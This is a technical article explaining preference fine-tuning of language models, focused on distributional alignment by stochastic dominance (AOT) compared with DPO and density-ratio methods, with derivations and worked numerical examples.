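# Preference fine-tuning by stochastic dominance of chosen over rejected responses

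## Preference data, implicit rewards and stochastic dominance

Preference fine-tuning is a late stage in training a language model. After the model has learned to predict text from a very large corpus, and usually after further training on example answers, developers adjust it using judgements that one response is better than another. Most methods compare responses two at a time. A smaller family compares the whole distribution of scores for preferred responses with the distribution for rejected ones, and requires the preferred scores to be higher at every quantile, from the lowest scores to the highest. Statisticians call this relation first-order stochastic dominance.

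The main example is Alignment via Optimal Transport (AOT). Melnyk, Mroueh and colleagues at IBM Research and the MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab proposed it in June 2024 in *Distributional Preference Alignment of LLMs via Optimal Transport*, and presented it later that year at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference. AOT's scores come from an older method, Direct Preference Optimization (DPO).

### Preference data and the reference policy

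A preference pair consists of a prompt $x$, a chosen response $y_+$ and a rejected response $y_-$. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual way to collect one, in which a model writes two responses to the same prompt and a human labeller picks the better. The pair does not record how much better the chosen response is. UltraFeedback Binarized, the paired dataset in the AOT experiments, has more than 60,000 pairs.

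Other datasets, BeaverTails (over 300,000 samples) and HelpSteer (around 35,000), have only one response per prompt, with ratings for attributes such as safety or helpfulness. To turn these into preference data, Melnyk and colleagues added up each response's ratings and split the dataset at the median, labeling the upper half chosen and the lower half rejected. "Chosen" here means rated above the median, rather than preferred over another answer to the same prompt, so a response can be chosen merely because its prompt was easy.

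A language model, called a "policy" in this literature, assigns a probability $\pi(y \mid x)$ to each possible response $y$ to a prompt $x$. The reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model from which fine-tuning starts, normally one already trained on example answers. When no such model is available, Rafailov and colleagues train a substitute to imitate the chosen responses.

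Suppose now that some reward function $r(x,y)$ gives a number to each response. The standard objective is to find the policy that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\; y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{\text{ref}})=\mathbb{E}_{x,\; y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right].$$

The second term, the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, is zero when the two policies agree and grows as $\pi$ moves probability onto responses that are rare under the reference policy. Beta sets the strength of this penalty. A reward model is accurate only on text like its training data, so the penalty discourages the policy from moving far from the reference, where bad answers can get high scores. The penalty also preserves variety. Raheja and Pochhi (2026) note in their survey of these methods, *From RLHF to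 Direct Alignment*, that without it the best policy puts all its probability on the single response with the highest reward.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) pursues this objective in two stages, first fitting a reward model to the preference pairs and then optimising the policy against it by reinforcement learning. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) replaces both stages with a single loss.

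### The DPO loss in four steps

**The optimal policy.** Fix one prompt. Changing the sign of the objective and dividing by beta turns the maximisation into the task of minimising $\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}) - r/\beta]$. Define

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{e^{r(x,y)/\beta}\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}{Z(x)},\qquad Z(x)=\sum_{y'} e^{r(x,y')/\beta}\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y'\mid x).$$

Dividing by $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Substituting $\log\pi_{\text{ref}} + r/\beta = \log\pi^* + \log Z(x)$ into the quantity to be minimised gives $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi^*) - \log Z(x)$. The last term does not depend on $\pi$, and a KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are equal. The best policy is therefore $\pi^*$, the reference policy with each response reweighted by $\exp(r/\beta)$. This formula is exact but cannot be used directly, because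 $Z(x)$ is a sum over every response the model could write.

**The reward in terms of the policy.** Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x).$$

The logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities is called the log-ratio, or implicit reward. We write it as $s_\theta(x,y)$ when the probability under the model in training, $\pi_\theta$, is in the numerator. It is positive if training has made the response more likely and negative if less likely. Rafailov and colleagues include the factor beta in the implicit reward.

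DPO assumes that rewards produce preferences according to the Bradley-Terry model, under which a labeller prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ with probability $\sigma(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2))$, where $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$. This probability depends only on the difference between the two rewards. Both responses answer the same prompt, so their rewards contain the same term $\beta\log Z(x)$, which cancels in the difference. DPO therefore avoids computing the intractable sum $Z(x)$.

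The term $\beta\log Z(x)$ cancels only when comparing responses to the same prompt. For responses to two different prompts $x$ and $x'$, the difference in reward is $\beta$ times the difference in log-ratios, plus $\beta\log Z(x)-\beta\log Z(x')$, which is unknown. A larger log-ratio on one prompt than on another therefore does not necessarily mean a larger reward, which complicates any method that sorts log-ratios from many prompts into one list.

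**The logistic loss.** What is left is ordinary maximum likelihood. Put the trained model in place of $\pi^*$ and minimise the negative log-probability of the labels that people actually gave:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_+,y_-)}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\,s_\theta(x,y_+)-s_\theta(x,y_-)\,]\big)\Big].$$

Suppose training moves the log-probability of a chosen response from −40 to −38 and that of the rejected one from −35 to −37. The log-ratios are then 2 and −2. With beta at 0.1, the default of Rafailov and colleagues, the loss on this pair is $-\log\sigma(0.4)$, about 0.51, down from 0.69 at the start of training, when both log-ratios were zero. The loss falls even though the rejected response is still more probable, because DPO measures change against the reference policy and not the final ranking. Adding the same amount to both log-ratios also leaves the loss unchanged,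 so the probability of the chosen response can fall during training provided that the probability of the rejected one falls faster. In *Lecture 6* of his course on RLHF, Nathan Lambert points to this drift in a run with the one-billion-parameter Olmo model.

The Bradley-Terry assumption is the weakest part of the derivation. It implies that preferences are transitive, but Raheja and Pochhi point out that human preferences are sometimes cyclic. The DPO loss can also be interpreted without this assumption. Melnyk and colleagues treat DPO as a soft version of the requirement that $s_\theta(x,y_+)\ge s_\theta(x,y_-)$ for every pair in the data. Under this interpretation, the logistic function is one of several possible penalties, and the requirement itself can be changed. AOT replaces the inequality between two numbers with an inequality between two distributions.

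### Quantiles and first-order dominance

The log-ratios of all the chosen responses form one distribution, and those of the rejected responses form another. To compare them level by level one needs the quantile function. Let $F_U(t)$ be the share of a distribution $U$ that lies at or below $t$. The quantile function runs the other way:

$$Q_U(p)=\inf\{t: F_U(t)\ge p\}.$$

The quantile function $Q_U$ takes a share $p$ and returns the smallest value that has at least that share of the distribution at or below it. For example, $Q_U(0.5)$ is the median. For a list of $n$ numbers, $Q_U$ is a step function that takes the values of the list in increasing order, with a step of width $1/n$ for each entry.

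$U$ dominates $V$ in the first order if

$$Q_U(p)\ge Q_V(p)\quad\text{for every } p \text{ between 0 and 1}.$$

An equivalent condition is $F_U(t)\le F_V(t)$ for every $t$, meaning that the share of $U$ at or below any threshold is never larger than that of $V$. *Impossibility of Distribution-Free Predictive Inference for Individual Treatment Effects* (2026) gives the definition in this form and adds that the inequality must be strict somewhere. The definition in the AOT paper lacks that clause, so any distribution dominates itself. Before the first training step, the trained model equals the reference policy and every log-ratio is zero, so the chosen distribution already weakly dominates the rejected one. A useful loss must therefore keep raising the chosen distribution relative to the rejected one even when weak dominance already holds.

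In the economics of choice under risk, $U$ dominates $V$ exactly when everyone who prefers more to less, whatever their attitude to risk, likes $U$ at least as well as $V$. This means that $\mathbb{E}[u(U)]\ge\mathbb{E}[u(V)]$ for every utility function $u$ that never decreases (and for which both averages exist). To prove this, suppose $p$ is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, so that $Q_U(p)$ has the distribution of $U$ and $Q_V(p)$ that of $V$. If $U$ dominates $V$, then $Q_U(p)\ge Q_V(p)$ for every $p$, so $u(Q_U(p))\ge u(Q_V(p))$, and averaging over $p$ gives the inequality. For the converse, consider the utility function that is 0 up to a threshold $t$ and 1 above it. Its average is the probability of a value above $t$, so the inequality gives $1-F_U(t)\ge 1-F_V(t)$ for every $t$, which is dominance.

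The utility function $u(x)=x$ is one of those covered, so dominance implies a mean at least as high. The reverse fails, as two distributions with three equally likely values show:

| Part of the distribution | U | V |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest third | −3 | 0 |
| Middle third | 4 | 1 |
| Highest third | 8 | 2 |
| Mean | 3 | 1 |

$U$ has three times the mean of $V$ but does not dominate it, because the lowest third of $U$ is worse. Someone who cares only about shortfalls below zero, with utility $\min(x,0)$, gets −1 on average from $U$ and 0 from $V$, so they pick $V$. $V$ does not dominate $U$ either. Dominance leaves many pairs of distributions unranked, whereas comparing means always gives a ranking. If the −3 in $U$ rose to 0, $U$ would dominate $V$.

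### The case for a distributional loss

Melnyk and colleagues criticize earlier methods for improving the reward of chosen over rejected responses one sample at a time, which does not by itself put the reward distribution of chosen responses above that of rejected ones. They want the preference to hold "not only on average but distributionally".

A model can have a lower average DPO loss than another even though it puts more pairs in the wrong order. Suppose there are a hundred pairs, beta is 0.1, and every rejected response has a log-ratio of zero. One model gives ninety of the chosen responses a log-ratio of 50 and the other ten a log-ratio of −5. A second model gives all hundred a log-ratio of 20. The average loss is about 0.103 for the first model and 0.127 for the second, although the first has ten pairs in the wrong order and the second has none. Only the second model's chosen log-ratios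 stochastically dominate the rejected ones, because a tenth of the first model's are below zero.

This is a fair argument for looking at the whole distribution when judging a model, but a weaker one for a new training loss. The gradient of the DPO loss weights each pair by $\sigma(\beta[s_\theta(x,y_-)-s_\theta(x,y_+)])$, which is 0.62 for the ten bad pairs and 0.007 for the ninety good ones, so further training would act mostly on the bad pairs. A loss that averages penalties over quantiles is also still an average. Because all the rejected log-ratios are equal in this example, sorting changes nothing, and AOT's logistic loss gives the same two figures as DPO's. Whether AOT imposes a stronger requirement than DPO in less artificial cases depends on how the two losses match chosen with rejected responses.

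There is also a practical motive, and it seems to me the sturdier one.

DPO requires pairs of chosen and rejected responses. Stochastic dominance only requires two collections of scores, so it can also be applied to unpaired data such as BeaverTails and HelpSteer. An earlier method, Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), handles such data too. AOT has an unpaired variant, which compares chosen with rejected log-ratios, and a paired variant, which compares the trained model with the reference policy.

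Researchers in portfolio choice and reinforcement learning had optimised under dominance requirements on one-dimensional quantities. Domingo-Enrich, Schiff and Mroueh (2022) then extended the approach to many dimensions in *Learning with Stochastic Orders*. They penalised image generators for violating the convex order, under which the dominant distribution is the more spread out. Melnyk and colleagues, including Mroueh, present AOT as a simpler instance of the same problem, with first-order dominance instead of the convex order and one number per response or pair instead of a high-dimensional object.

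## The paired and the unpaired requirement

DPO's requirement on a preference pair, $s_\theta(x,y_+)\ge s_\theta(x,y_-)$, involves four probabilities: those of the chosen and the rejected response, each under the trained model and under the reference policy. Rearranging the terms puts the trained model on one side and the reference policy on the other:

$$m_\theta=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_+\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_-\mid x)}\;\;\ge\;\;\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_+\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_-\mid x)}=m_{\text{ref}}.$$

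Each side is now a margin under a single model, the log of the ratio of the chosen response's probability to the rejected one's. For one pair, the two forms are the same inequality. They are no longer equivalent once a distribution replaces each side, so Melnyk and colleagues define two requirements.

### The two definitions

The unpaired requirement (Definition 1 in the AOT paper) starts from two separate distributions of prompts with responses, $\mu_+$ for the chosen and $\mu_-$ for the rejected. Let $(X_+,Y_+)$ be a draw from $\mu_+$ and $(X_-,Y_-)$ a draw from $\mu_-$. The trained model meets the requirement if

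$$s_\theta(X_+,Y_+)\ \text{ dominates }\ s_\theta(X_-,Y_-).$$

Every quantile of the chosen responses' log-ratios must be at least as large as the same quantile for the rejected responses. The chosen and rejected responses do not need to be paired, and they may come from different prompts.

The paired requirement (Definition 2) needs triples of a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected response. It compares two models on the same triples and requires the distribution of $m_\theta$ to dominate that of $m_{\text{ref}}$. The distribution of $m_{\text{ref}}$ stays fixed throughout training because the reference policy is frozen, whereas in the unpaired requirement both distributions change.

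A model that satisfies DPO's inequality on every pair meets both requirements. If each chosen log-ratio is at least as large as the rejected one it is paired with, then no threshold can have more chosen than rejected log-ratios below it, and the same argument works for margins. The converse is false. Suppose two pairs have reference margins of 2 and 0, and training changes them to 1 and 3. In sorted order, the trained margins are 1 and 3 and the reference margins are 0 and 2, so the paired requirement holds even though the first pair's margin fell.

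Whether this model also meets the unpaired requirement depends on the log-ratios behind the margins. Suppose they are 0 (chosen) and 1 (rejected) on the first pair, and 3 and 0 on the second. The sorted chosen list is then 0, 3 and the sorted rejected list is 0, 1, so the requirement holds. If both log-ratios on the first pair were lower by 5, the lists would be −5, 3 and −4, 0, and the requirement would fail, although every margin would be the same. With the original log-ratios but reference margins of 0 and 0, the trained margins are −1 and 3, so the unpaired requirement holds and the paired one fails.

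Adding the same number to both log-ratios of a prompt never affects the paired requirement, even if the number varies from prompt to prompt. The unpaired requirement is guaranteed to be unaffected only if the number is the same for every prompt.

### Where the two collections come from

Paired data can also be used to train the unpaired variant, by putting all the chosen responses in one collection and all the rejected ones in another and discarding the pairing. Melnyk and colleagues did this with UltraFeedback Binarized so they could train both variants on the same data. Each prompt then appears once in each collection.

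For HelpSteer and BeaverTails, a response's label depends on whether its summed ratings fall above or below the median. Suppose four responses have totals of 4, 7, 8 and 15. The median is 7.5, so the responses with 8 and 15 are labelled chosen and those with 4 and 7 rejected. The responses with 7 and 8 get opposite labels despite differing by only one point, while those with 8 and 15 get the same label despite differing by seven. Summing the ratings also lets a high rating on one attribute make up for a low rating on another.

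Melnyk and colleagues describe these datasets as having one response per prompt, so the split also puts each prompt in only one of the two collections. The chosen and rejected responses therefore answer different prompts, and prompts whose responses tend to get high ratings are more common in the chosen collection.

### The normalising term across prompts

As in DPO, the term $\beta\log Z(x)$ drops out between two responses to the same prompt. Under an optimal policy, their difference in reward is therefore a difference of margins:

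$$r(x,y_+)-r(x,y_-)=\beta\,[\,s_\theta(x,y_+)-s_\theta(x,y_-)\,]=\beta\,(m_\theta-m_{\text{ref}}).$$

Neither margin contains $Z(x)$, so sorting margins from many prompts cannot reintroduce it. In the paired variant, however, sorting may pair the trained margin of one prompt with the reference margin of another. The gap between them is then the first prompt's difference in reward (divided by beta) plus the difference between the two prompts' reference margins. Reference margins vary a good deal for reasons unrelated to quality. For example, a long response usually has a much lower probability than a short one.

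The missing term does matter in the unpaired variant. Suppose beta is 1 and there are two prompts, A and B, each with two possible responses that have probability 0.5 under the reference policy. The rewards are 10 and 9 on prompt A, and 1 and 0 on prompt B. On each prompt, the optimal policy multiplies each response's probability by $e^{r}$, where $r$ is its reward, and rescales the results to sum to 1. The rescaled probabilities depend only on the difference between the two rewards, which is 1 on both prompts, so the better response gets probability $e/(1+e)\approx0.73$ on both.

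| Response | Reward | Optimal probability | Log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, better | 10 | 0.73 | 0.38 |
| A, worse | 9 | 0.27 | −0.62 |
| B, better | 1 | 0.73 | 0.38 |
| B, worse | 0 | 0.27 | −0.62 |

For both prompts, the log-ratio is $\log(0.73/0.5)$ for the better response and $\log(0.27/0.5)$ for the worse one. Adding $\log Z$, which is 9.62 for prompt A and 0.62 for prompt B, recovers the rewards. Without $\log Z$, B's better response ranks above A's worse one, even though their rewards are 1 and 9 respectively.

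If these four responses came as two preference pairs, dominance would hold despite the wrong ranking, because the chosen log-ratios are both 0.38 and the rejected ones are both −0.62. More generally, if the chosen response has the higher reward in every pair, the optimal policy satisfies DPO's inequality on every pair and hence both distributional requirements.

When the labels come from a split of absolute ratings, however, the optimal policy can violate the unpaired requirement. Suppose the data contain only A's worse response, with reward 9, and B's better one, with reward 1. The split labels A's response as chosen and B's as rejected. Under the optimal policy, the chosen response has a log-ratio of −0.62 and the rejected one has 0.38, which violates the requirement. A policy that gives A's response a probability of 0.7 and B's a probability of 0.3 meets the requirement, with log-ratios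 of 0.34 and −0.51. But its average reward over the two prompts is 4.8, lower than the reference policy's 5.0 and the optimal policy's 5.23.

I chose this example to make the conflict stark. In a large dataset, the labels also carry information about the responses, and a network trained on thousands of prompts can learn what good answers have in common. The harm from the split depends on how much ratings vary between prompts compared with between answers to the same prompt. The problem also comes partly from the labels, so it can affect KTO, which trains on the same ones.

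*Offline Regularised Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models Alignment* (2024) points out that, in general, when each example has only one response, the normalising term no longer cancels and a method has to learn it explicitly. Unpaired AOT leaves the term out.

### Whether differences between prompts should count

One can reply that leaving out $Z(x)$ is a good thing. In the derivation of the optimal policy, the standard objective for a single prompt (reward minus the KL penalty) equals $\beta\log Z(x)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$, whose maximum is $\beta\log Z(x)$. The log-ratio times $\beta$ is therefore the reward of a response minus the best penalised score any policy could reach on that prompt, so it measures how good the response is for that prompt.

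A model cannot choose its prompts, so it is arguably right to compare how good each response is for its prompt. The best possible answer should count as a success even if the question has no good answer. A policy also cannot represent anything else, because adding nine points to both rewards on prompt B makes them equal to those on prompt A without changing any optimal probability.

I find this convincing for paired data, where the labels are also relative to the prompt. Melnyk and colleagues offer some indirect support, since the unpaired variant beat the paired one on four of the five base models they trained on UltraFeedback Binarized, as judged by another language model. The reply does not help when the labels come from splitting absolute ratings at the median, because those labels reflect differences between prompts that the log-ratios leave out. An optimal policy may therefore be unable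 to produce the required ranking. Comparing each rating with the average for its own prompt would fix the mismatch, but this requires several rated responses per prompt.

### The reference policy already meets both requirements

Melnyk and colleagues first pose the task as finding a policy, within a given class of models, that meets the requirement. The reference policy always meets it, regardless of the data and even if the policy is poor. Its log-ratios are all zero, so it meets the unpaired requirement with equality. It also meets the paired requirement with equality, because $m_\theta$ and $m_{\text{ref}}$ are then equal for every triple.

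A policy can therefore satisfy the dominance requirement without learning anything. The AOT paper assumes that the model class contains a policy meeting the unpaired requirement (Assumption 4). This already follows from its assumption that the class contains the reference policy (Assumption 3), because the reference policy meets the requirement.

Requiring a strict inequality somewhere would rule out little besides the reference policy. A model that raised a single chosen log-ratio from 0 to 0.001 and left the others at zero would pass. Multiplying all the log-ratios by the same positive number preserves dominance, so the requirement does not fix how far the model should move. A model that lowered the log-probability of every response in the data by 100 would still meet the non-strict requirement, with equality. Any training signal has to come from the penalty that turns the requirement into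 a loss.

### Unpaired methods that name their target

Another group of methods uses the same kind of unpaired data but begins by stating which policy training should produce. Higuchi and Suzuki (2025), in *Direct Density Ratio Optimization*, take as their target $p^+(y\mid x)$, the distribution of responses that annotators label as preferred. They assume that the reference policy is a mixture of this distribution and its counterpart $p^-$ for non-preferred responses:

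$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)=\alpha\,p^+(y\mid x)+(1-\alpha)\,p^-(y\mid x).$$

One can read this as the reference policy writing a response and an annotator accepting or refusing it, with the same chance of acceptance $\alpha$ on every prompt. The method then estimates the ratio $p^-/p^+$ from the accepted and refused responses. This ratio becomes unbounded where accepted responses are very rare, which makes training unstable. Transforming the loss stabilised it.

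Takahashi, Iwata and colleagues (2026), in *Relative Density Ratio Optimization for Stable and Statistically Consistent Model Alignment*, object that this transformation invalidates the original guarantee. Their method, RDRO, keeps the target and the mixture assumption but estimates $p^+/\pi_{\text{ref}}$ instead, which can never exceed $1/\alpha$. The model's own estimate of this ratio is $\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}}$, the exponential of the log-ratio. Writing $s$ for the log-ratio and $\varphi(s)=\log(1+e^s)$, the loss is

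$$(1+\alpha)\,\varphi(s)-s\ \text{ on a preferred response},\qquad (1-\alpha)\,\varphi(s)\ \text{ on a non-preferred one},$$

averaged over each collection and added up.

Under the mixture assumption, a given response contributes $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\varphi(s)+p^+[\varphi(s)-s]$ to the expected loss. Setting the derivative with respect to $s$ to zero gives $e^s=p^+/\pi_{\text{ref}}$, so the loss is smallest when $\pi_\theta=p^+$. The reference policy therefore minimizes the loss only if annotators' preferences make no difference, so that $p^+=\pi_{\text{ref}}$.

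Takahashi and colleagues use this to prove statistical consistency, meaning that the expected squared difference between the trained policy's probabilities and $p^+$ goes to zero as both collections grow, provided that the model class contains $p^+$. The proof doesn't assume a Bradley-Terry model or any other theory of how people compare answers. In their paper, "true human preference" means whatever distribution the annotator's labels define, and the annotator for one of their two datasets is a language model, GPT-3.5-turbo.

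The mixture assumption brings the normalising term back in another form. By Bayes' rule,

$$p^+(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,P(\text{preferred}\mid x,y)}{P(\text{preferred}\mid x)}.$$

This is the optimal policy of the standard objective for the reward $\beta\log P(\text{preferred}\mid x,y)$, and its normalising term $Z(x)$ is $P(\text{preferred}\mid x)$. Assuming the same acceptance rate $\alpha$ on every prompt therefore means assuming that $Z(x)$ is constant. The two-prompt example violates this assumption. If all four rewards are split at their median, both of A's responses are labelled preferred and neither of B's is, so the acceptance rate is 1 for A and 0 for B.

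More data does not repair a wrong $\alpha$. Consider a prompt with two equally likely responses that annotators accept 90 and 60 percent of the time. The true acceptance rate is 0.75, $p^+$ is 0.6 and 0.4, and $p^-$ is 0.2 and 0.8. If one sets $\alpha$ to 0.5 and writes $q$ for the trained probability of the first response, the expected RDRO loss on this prompt is

$$\log(1+2q)+\log(3-2q)-0.6\log(2q)-0.4\log(2-2q).$$

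It is smallest at $q\approx0.68$ rather than at the target of 0.6, though in this case the error still favours the better response. Takahashi and colleagues acknowledge that acceptance rates may vary between prompts in both their datasets, and suggest estimating a separate $\alpha$ for each prompt. They also report that RDRO's results depend little on $\alpha$.

In their experiments, RDRO did better than the earlier density-ratio method on only one of the two kinds of unpaired data. In the first dataset, each prompt has either a preferred or a non-preferred response, but not both. An eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model trained on it with RDRO had a win rate of 17.3 percent on AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which a language model judges responses against those of a baseline model. The win rate was 15.7 percent with the earlier method and 9.3 percent with KTO. The second dataset was made by splitting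 up pairs, so every prompt has both a preferred and a non-preferred response. On it, RDRO and the earlier method were about level, at 17.1 and 17.3 percent. Takahashi and colleagues suggest that having both responses makes alignment easier. That would fit the problem with $Z(x)$, but the datasets differ in other ways too, and the comparison did not include AOT.

No published work appears to describe the policy that minimises the AOT loss. The theorems of Melnyk and colleagues bound how far the trained model's score distributions are from dominance, but they don't determine what the model will write. *An Introduction to Sliced Optimal Transport* (Nguyen, 2025), a survey of methods based on one-dimensional transport, restates both requirements and describes the minimisation as finding a "best implicit projection" of the data distributions, but gives no formula for the resulting policy. DPO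 has such a formula if the Bradley-Terry model holds, and RDRO has one if the acceptance rate is constant. Both conditions are doubtful, but a user at least knows what each method would converge to if its condition held.

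## Penalising violations of dominance

To turn a dominance requirement into a loss, Melnyk and colleagues apply a function $h$ to the gap between matching quantiles and average the result over all quantiles:

$$\varepsilon(\theta)=\int_0^1 h\big(Q_U(p)-Q_V(p)\big)\,dp.$$

$U$ and $V$ are the chosen and rejected log-ratios in the unpaired variant, and the trained and reference margins in the paired variant. The gap $x=Q_U(p)-Q_V(p)$ is negative wherever dominance fails.

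The derivative $h'(x)$ determines how strongly training moves each quantile. Gradient descent widens the gap at a quantile if the derivative is negative, narrows it if positive, and leaves it unchanged if zero.

### Counting and measuring violations

The simplest penalty is the 0/1 loss, which is 1 if $x<0$ and 0 otherwise. Its integral is the share of quantiles at which dominance fails. In the earlier example, $U$ has the values −3, 4 and 8 and $V$ has 0, 1 and 2. The gaps are −3, 3 and 6, so the loss is 1/3. It would still be 1/3 if the lowest value of $U$ were −300. The derivative is zero on both sides of the jump, so gradient descent cannot reduce the loss. Melnyk and colleagues add that when dominance cannot be achieved, ignoring the size of violations could produce risky policies.

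The hinge $(-x)_+$, which is $-x$ if that is positive and 0 otherwise, measures the size of each violation. In the example its integral is $(3+0+0)/3=1$. The Wasserstein-1 distance between two distributions on a line is the average absolute difference between their matching quantiles. The hinge integral is this distance from $U$ to the nearest distribution that dominates $V$. If $W$ dominates $V$, then $Q_W(p)$ is at least $Q_V(p)$, so wherever $Q_U(p)$ is below $Q_V(p)$, $Q_W(p)$ exceeds $Q_U(p)$ by at least the size of the violation. The distribution whose quantile function is the larger of $Q_U$ and $Q_V$ at each $p$ attains this minimum. In the example it has the values 0, 4 and 8.

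Squaring the hinge gives $(-x)_+^2$, whose integral in the example is 3. By the same argument, this integral is the squared Wasserstein-2 distance to the nearest dominating distribution, where Wasserstein-2 is the root of the average squared difference between quantiles. In *An optimal transportation approach for assessing almost stochastic order*, del Barrio, Cuesta-Albertos and Matrán (2017) let both distributions move and get half this value. The total squared movement is then smallest when the two quantiles in each violation move $|x|/2$ towards each other, which contributes $2(|x|/2)^2 = x^2/2$. Their version suits unpaired AOT, and the version that moves only $U$ suits paired AOT. The factor of a half does not affect which policy is best.

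The hinge and its square weight large and small violations differently. If two quantiles have gaps of −2 and 0, the average hinge is 1, the same as if both gaps were −1, but the average squared hinge is 2 rather than 1. The squared hinge therefore penalises a few large violations more than many small ones with the same total. Minimising it also removes small violations slowly, because its derivative, $2x$ for negative $x$, shrinks with the violation, whereas the hinge's derivative is −1 for every violation. Melnyk and colleagues warn that with a plain squared hinge a policy could end up slightly below the baseline without beating it at any quantile.

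All three integrals are zero exactly when $U$ dominates $V$. Quantile functions are continuous from the left, so a violation at one $p$ extends over a short interval below it and makes each integral positive.

### Penalties that act at a gap of zero

A loss that is zero under dominance is also zero at the start of training, when every gap is 0. The derivative of the squared hinge is also zero there, so the first gradient is zero and the model does not change. The plain hinge has a corner at 0, where any slope between −1 and 0 is a valid choice. PyTorch, which Melnyk and colleagues used, chooses zero, so in practice the plain hinge would not change the model either.

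Melnyk and colleagues use three penalties that have a slope at zero, each with a parameter beta. The table gives their values at three gaps with beta set to 1, next to the penalties without beta, with derivatives in brackets.

| Penalty $h(x)$ | Gap −2 | Gap 0 | Gap 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0/1 loss | 1 (0) | 0 (jump) | 0 (0) |
| Hinge, $(-x)_+$ | 2 (−1) | 0 (corner) | 0 (0) |
| Squared hinge, $(-x)_+^2$ | 4 (−4) | 0 (0) | 0 (0) |
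| Squared hinge with margin, $(\beta-x)_+^2$ | 9 (−6) | 1 (−2) | 0 (0) |
| Logistic, $\log(1+e^{-\beta x})$ | 2.13 (−0.88) | 0.69 (−0.50) | 0.13 (−0.12) |
| Least squares, $(\beta-x)^2$ | 9 (−6) | 1 (−2) | 1 (+2) |

With a margin of $\beta$, the squared hinge penalises every quantile of $U$ that is less than $\beta$ above the matching quantile of $V$. Its integral is zero exactly when $U$ dominates a copy of $V$ shifted up by $\beta$.

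The logistic penalty never reaches zero and never stops pushing, although the push fades as the gap grows. Its derivative is $-\beta\,\sigma(-\beta x)$. For large beta, the penalty divided by beta is close to the plain hinge. For small beta, it is nearly a straight line over a wide range of gaps:

$$\log(1+e^{-\beta x})\approx\log 2-\frac{\beta x}{2}+\frac{\beta^2x^2}{8}.$$

The average of $x$ over all quantiles is the mean of $U$ minus the mean of $V$. When beta is small compared with the reciprocal of the typical gap, the logistic loss therefore rewards a higher mean and depends little on which quantiles fall short. In the example with gaps of −3, 3 and 6, the loss at beta 1 is 1.03, worse than the 0.69 for two equal distributions. At beta 0.01 it is 0.683, slightly better than for equal distributions, even though $U$ does not dominate $V$.

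The code that Melnyk and colleagues published also has a label-smoothing option, which mixes in a small share $\epsilon$ of the penalty for the opposite ordering. The combined loss is smallest at a finite gap of $\log((1-\epsilon)/\epsilon)/\beta$, so training shrinks any larger gap. With $\epsilon = 0.1$ and $\beta = 0.01$, that gap is about 220.

Least squares pulls back at a much earlier point. A gap larger than beta costs as much as one that is too small by the same amount, so the integral is zero only if $U$ is an exact copy of $V$ shifted up by beta. In the example with beta at 1, the three quantiles cost 16, 4 and 25. The largest cost falls on the highest quantile, where $U$ is 6 ahead, and exceeds the cost of the violation. Expanding the square shows what this loss trades off:

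$$\int_0^1(\beta-x)^2\,dp=W_2^2(U,V)-2\beta\,\big(\mathbb{E}[U]-\mathbb{E}[V]\big)+\beta^2,$$

where $W_2$ is the Wasserstein-2 distance between $U$ and $V$. The first term pulls the two distributions together and only the second pushes them apart. Such a penalty does have a use, because a target gap settles how far the model should move, which dominance leaves open. Melnyk and colleagues took least squares from Identity Policy Optimization (IPO), a method that applies it to pairs.

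### Surrogates for a count

The 0/1 loss counts violations across quantiles in AOT, much as it counts mistakes across examples in classification. A classifier that separates two classes gives each example a score, which is positive if the example is on the correct side, and the number of mistakes is a sum of 0/1 losses. This sum is flat almost everywhere, so classifiers are usually trained by minimising a convex function that lies above it, called a surrogate. Melnyk and colleagues cite a 2006 analysis of surrogates by Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe.

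The average surrogate loss gives an upper bound on the share of quantiles that violate dominance. For any negative gap, the squared hinge with margin is more than $\beta^2$ and the logistic penalty is more than $\log 2$, so dividing the average loss by $\beta^2$ or $\log 2$ gives the bound. With $\beta = 1$, an average squared hinge of 0.05 means that dominance fails at no more than 5 percent of quantiles. With $\beta = 0.01$, the same guarantee requires an average of 0.000005. The logistic loss would have to fall to about 0.035, which takes gaps of more than 300 when $\beta = 0.01$. Least squares gives the same kind of bound as the squared hinge, but Melnyk and colleagues do not count it as a relaxation of the 0/1 loss. It rises again for gaps above $\beta$, so a high value may come from quantiles with no violation.

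The analogy with classification does not hold at the start of training. An untrained classifier makes mistakes that the surrogate helps reduce, whereas an untrained AOT model has no violations, so its 0/1 loss is already at its minimum. The model learns only from the part of the surrogate that differs from the violation count, which is its slope at and above zero. Calling the surrogate a "relaxation" therefore understates how much the choice of penalty and of beta matters.

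### Almost stochastic dominance

Exact dominance is often too strict to be useful. One normal distribution dominates another only if their variances are equal, since otherwise the wider one has lower quantiles far enough into the lower tail and higher quantiles far enough into the upper tail. Economists and statisticians have weakened the relation to allow small violations, and Melnyk and colleagues cite this work as the motivation for their penalties.

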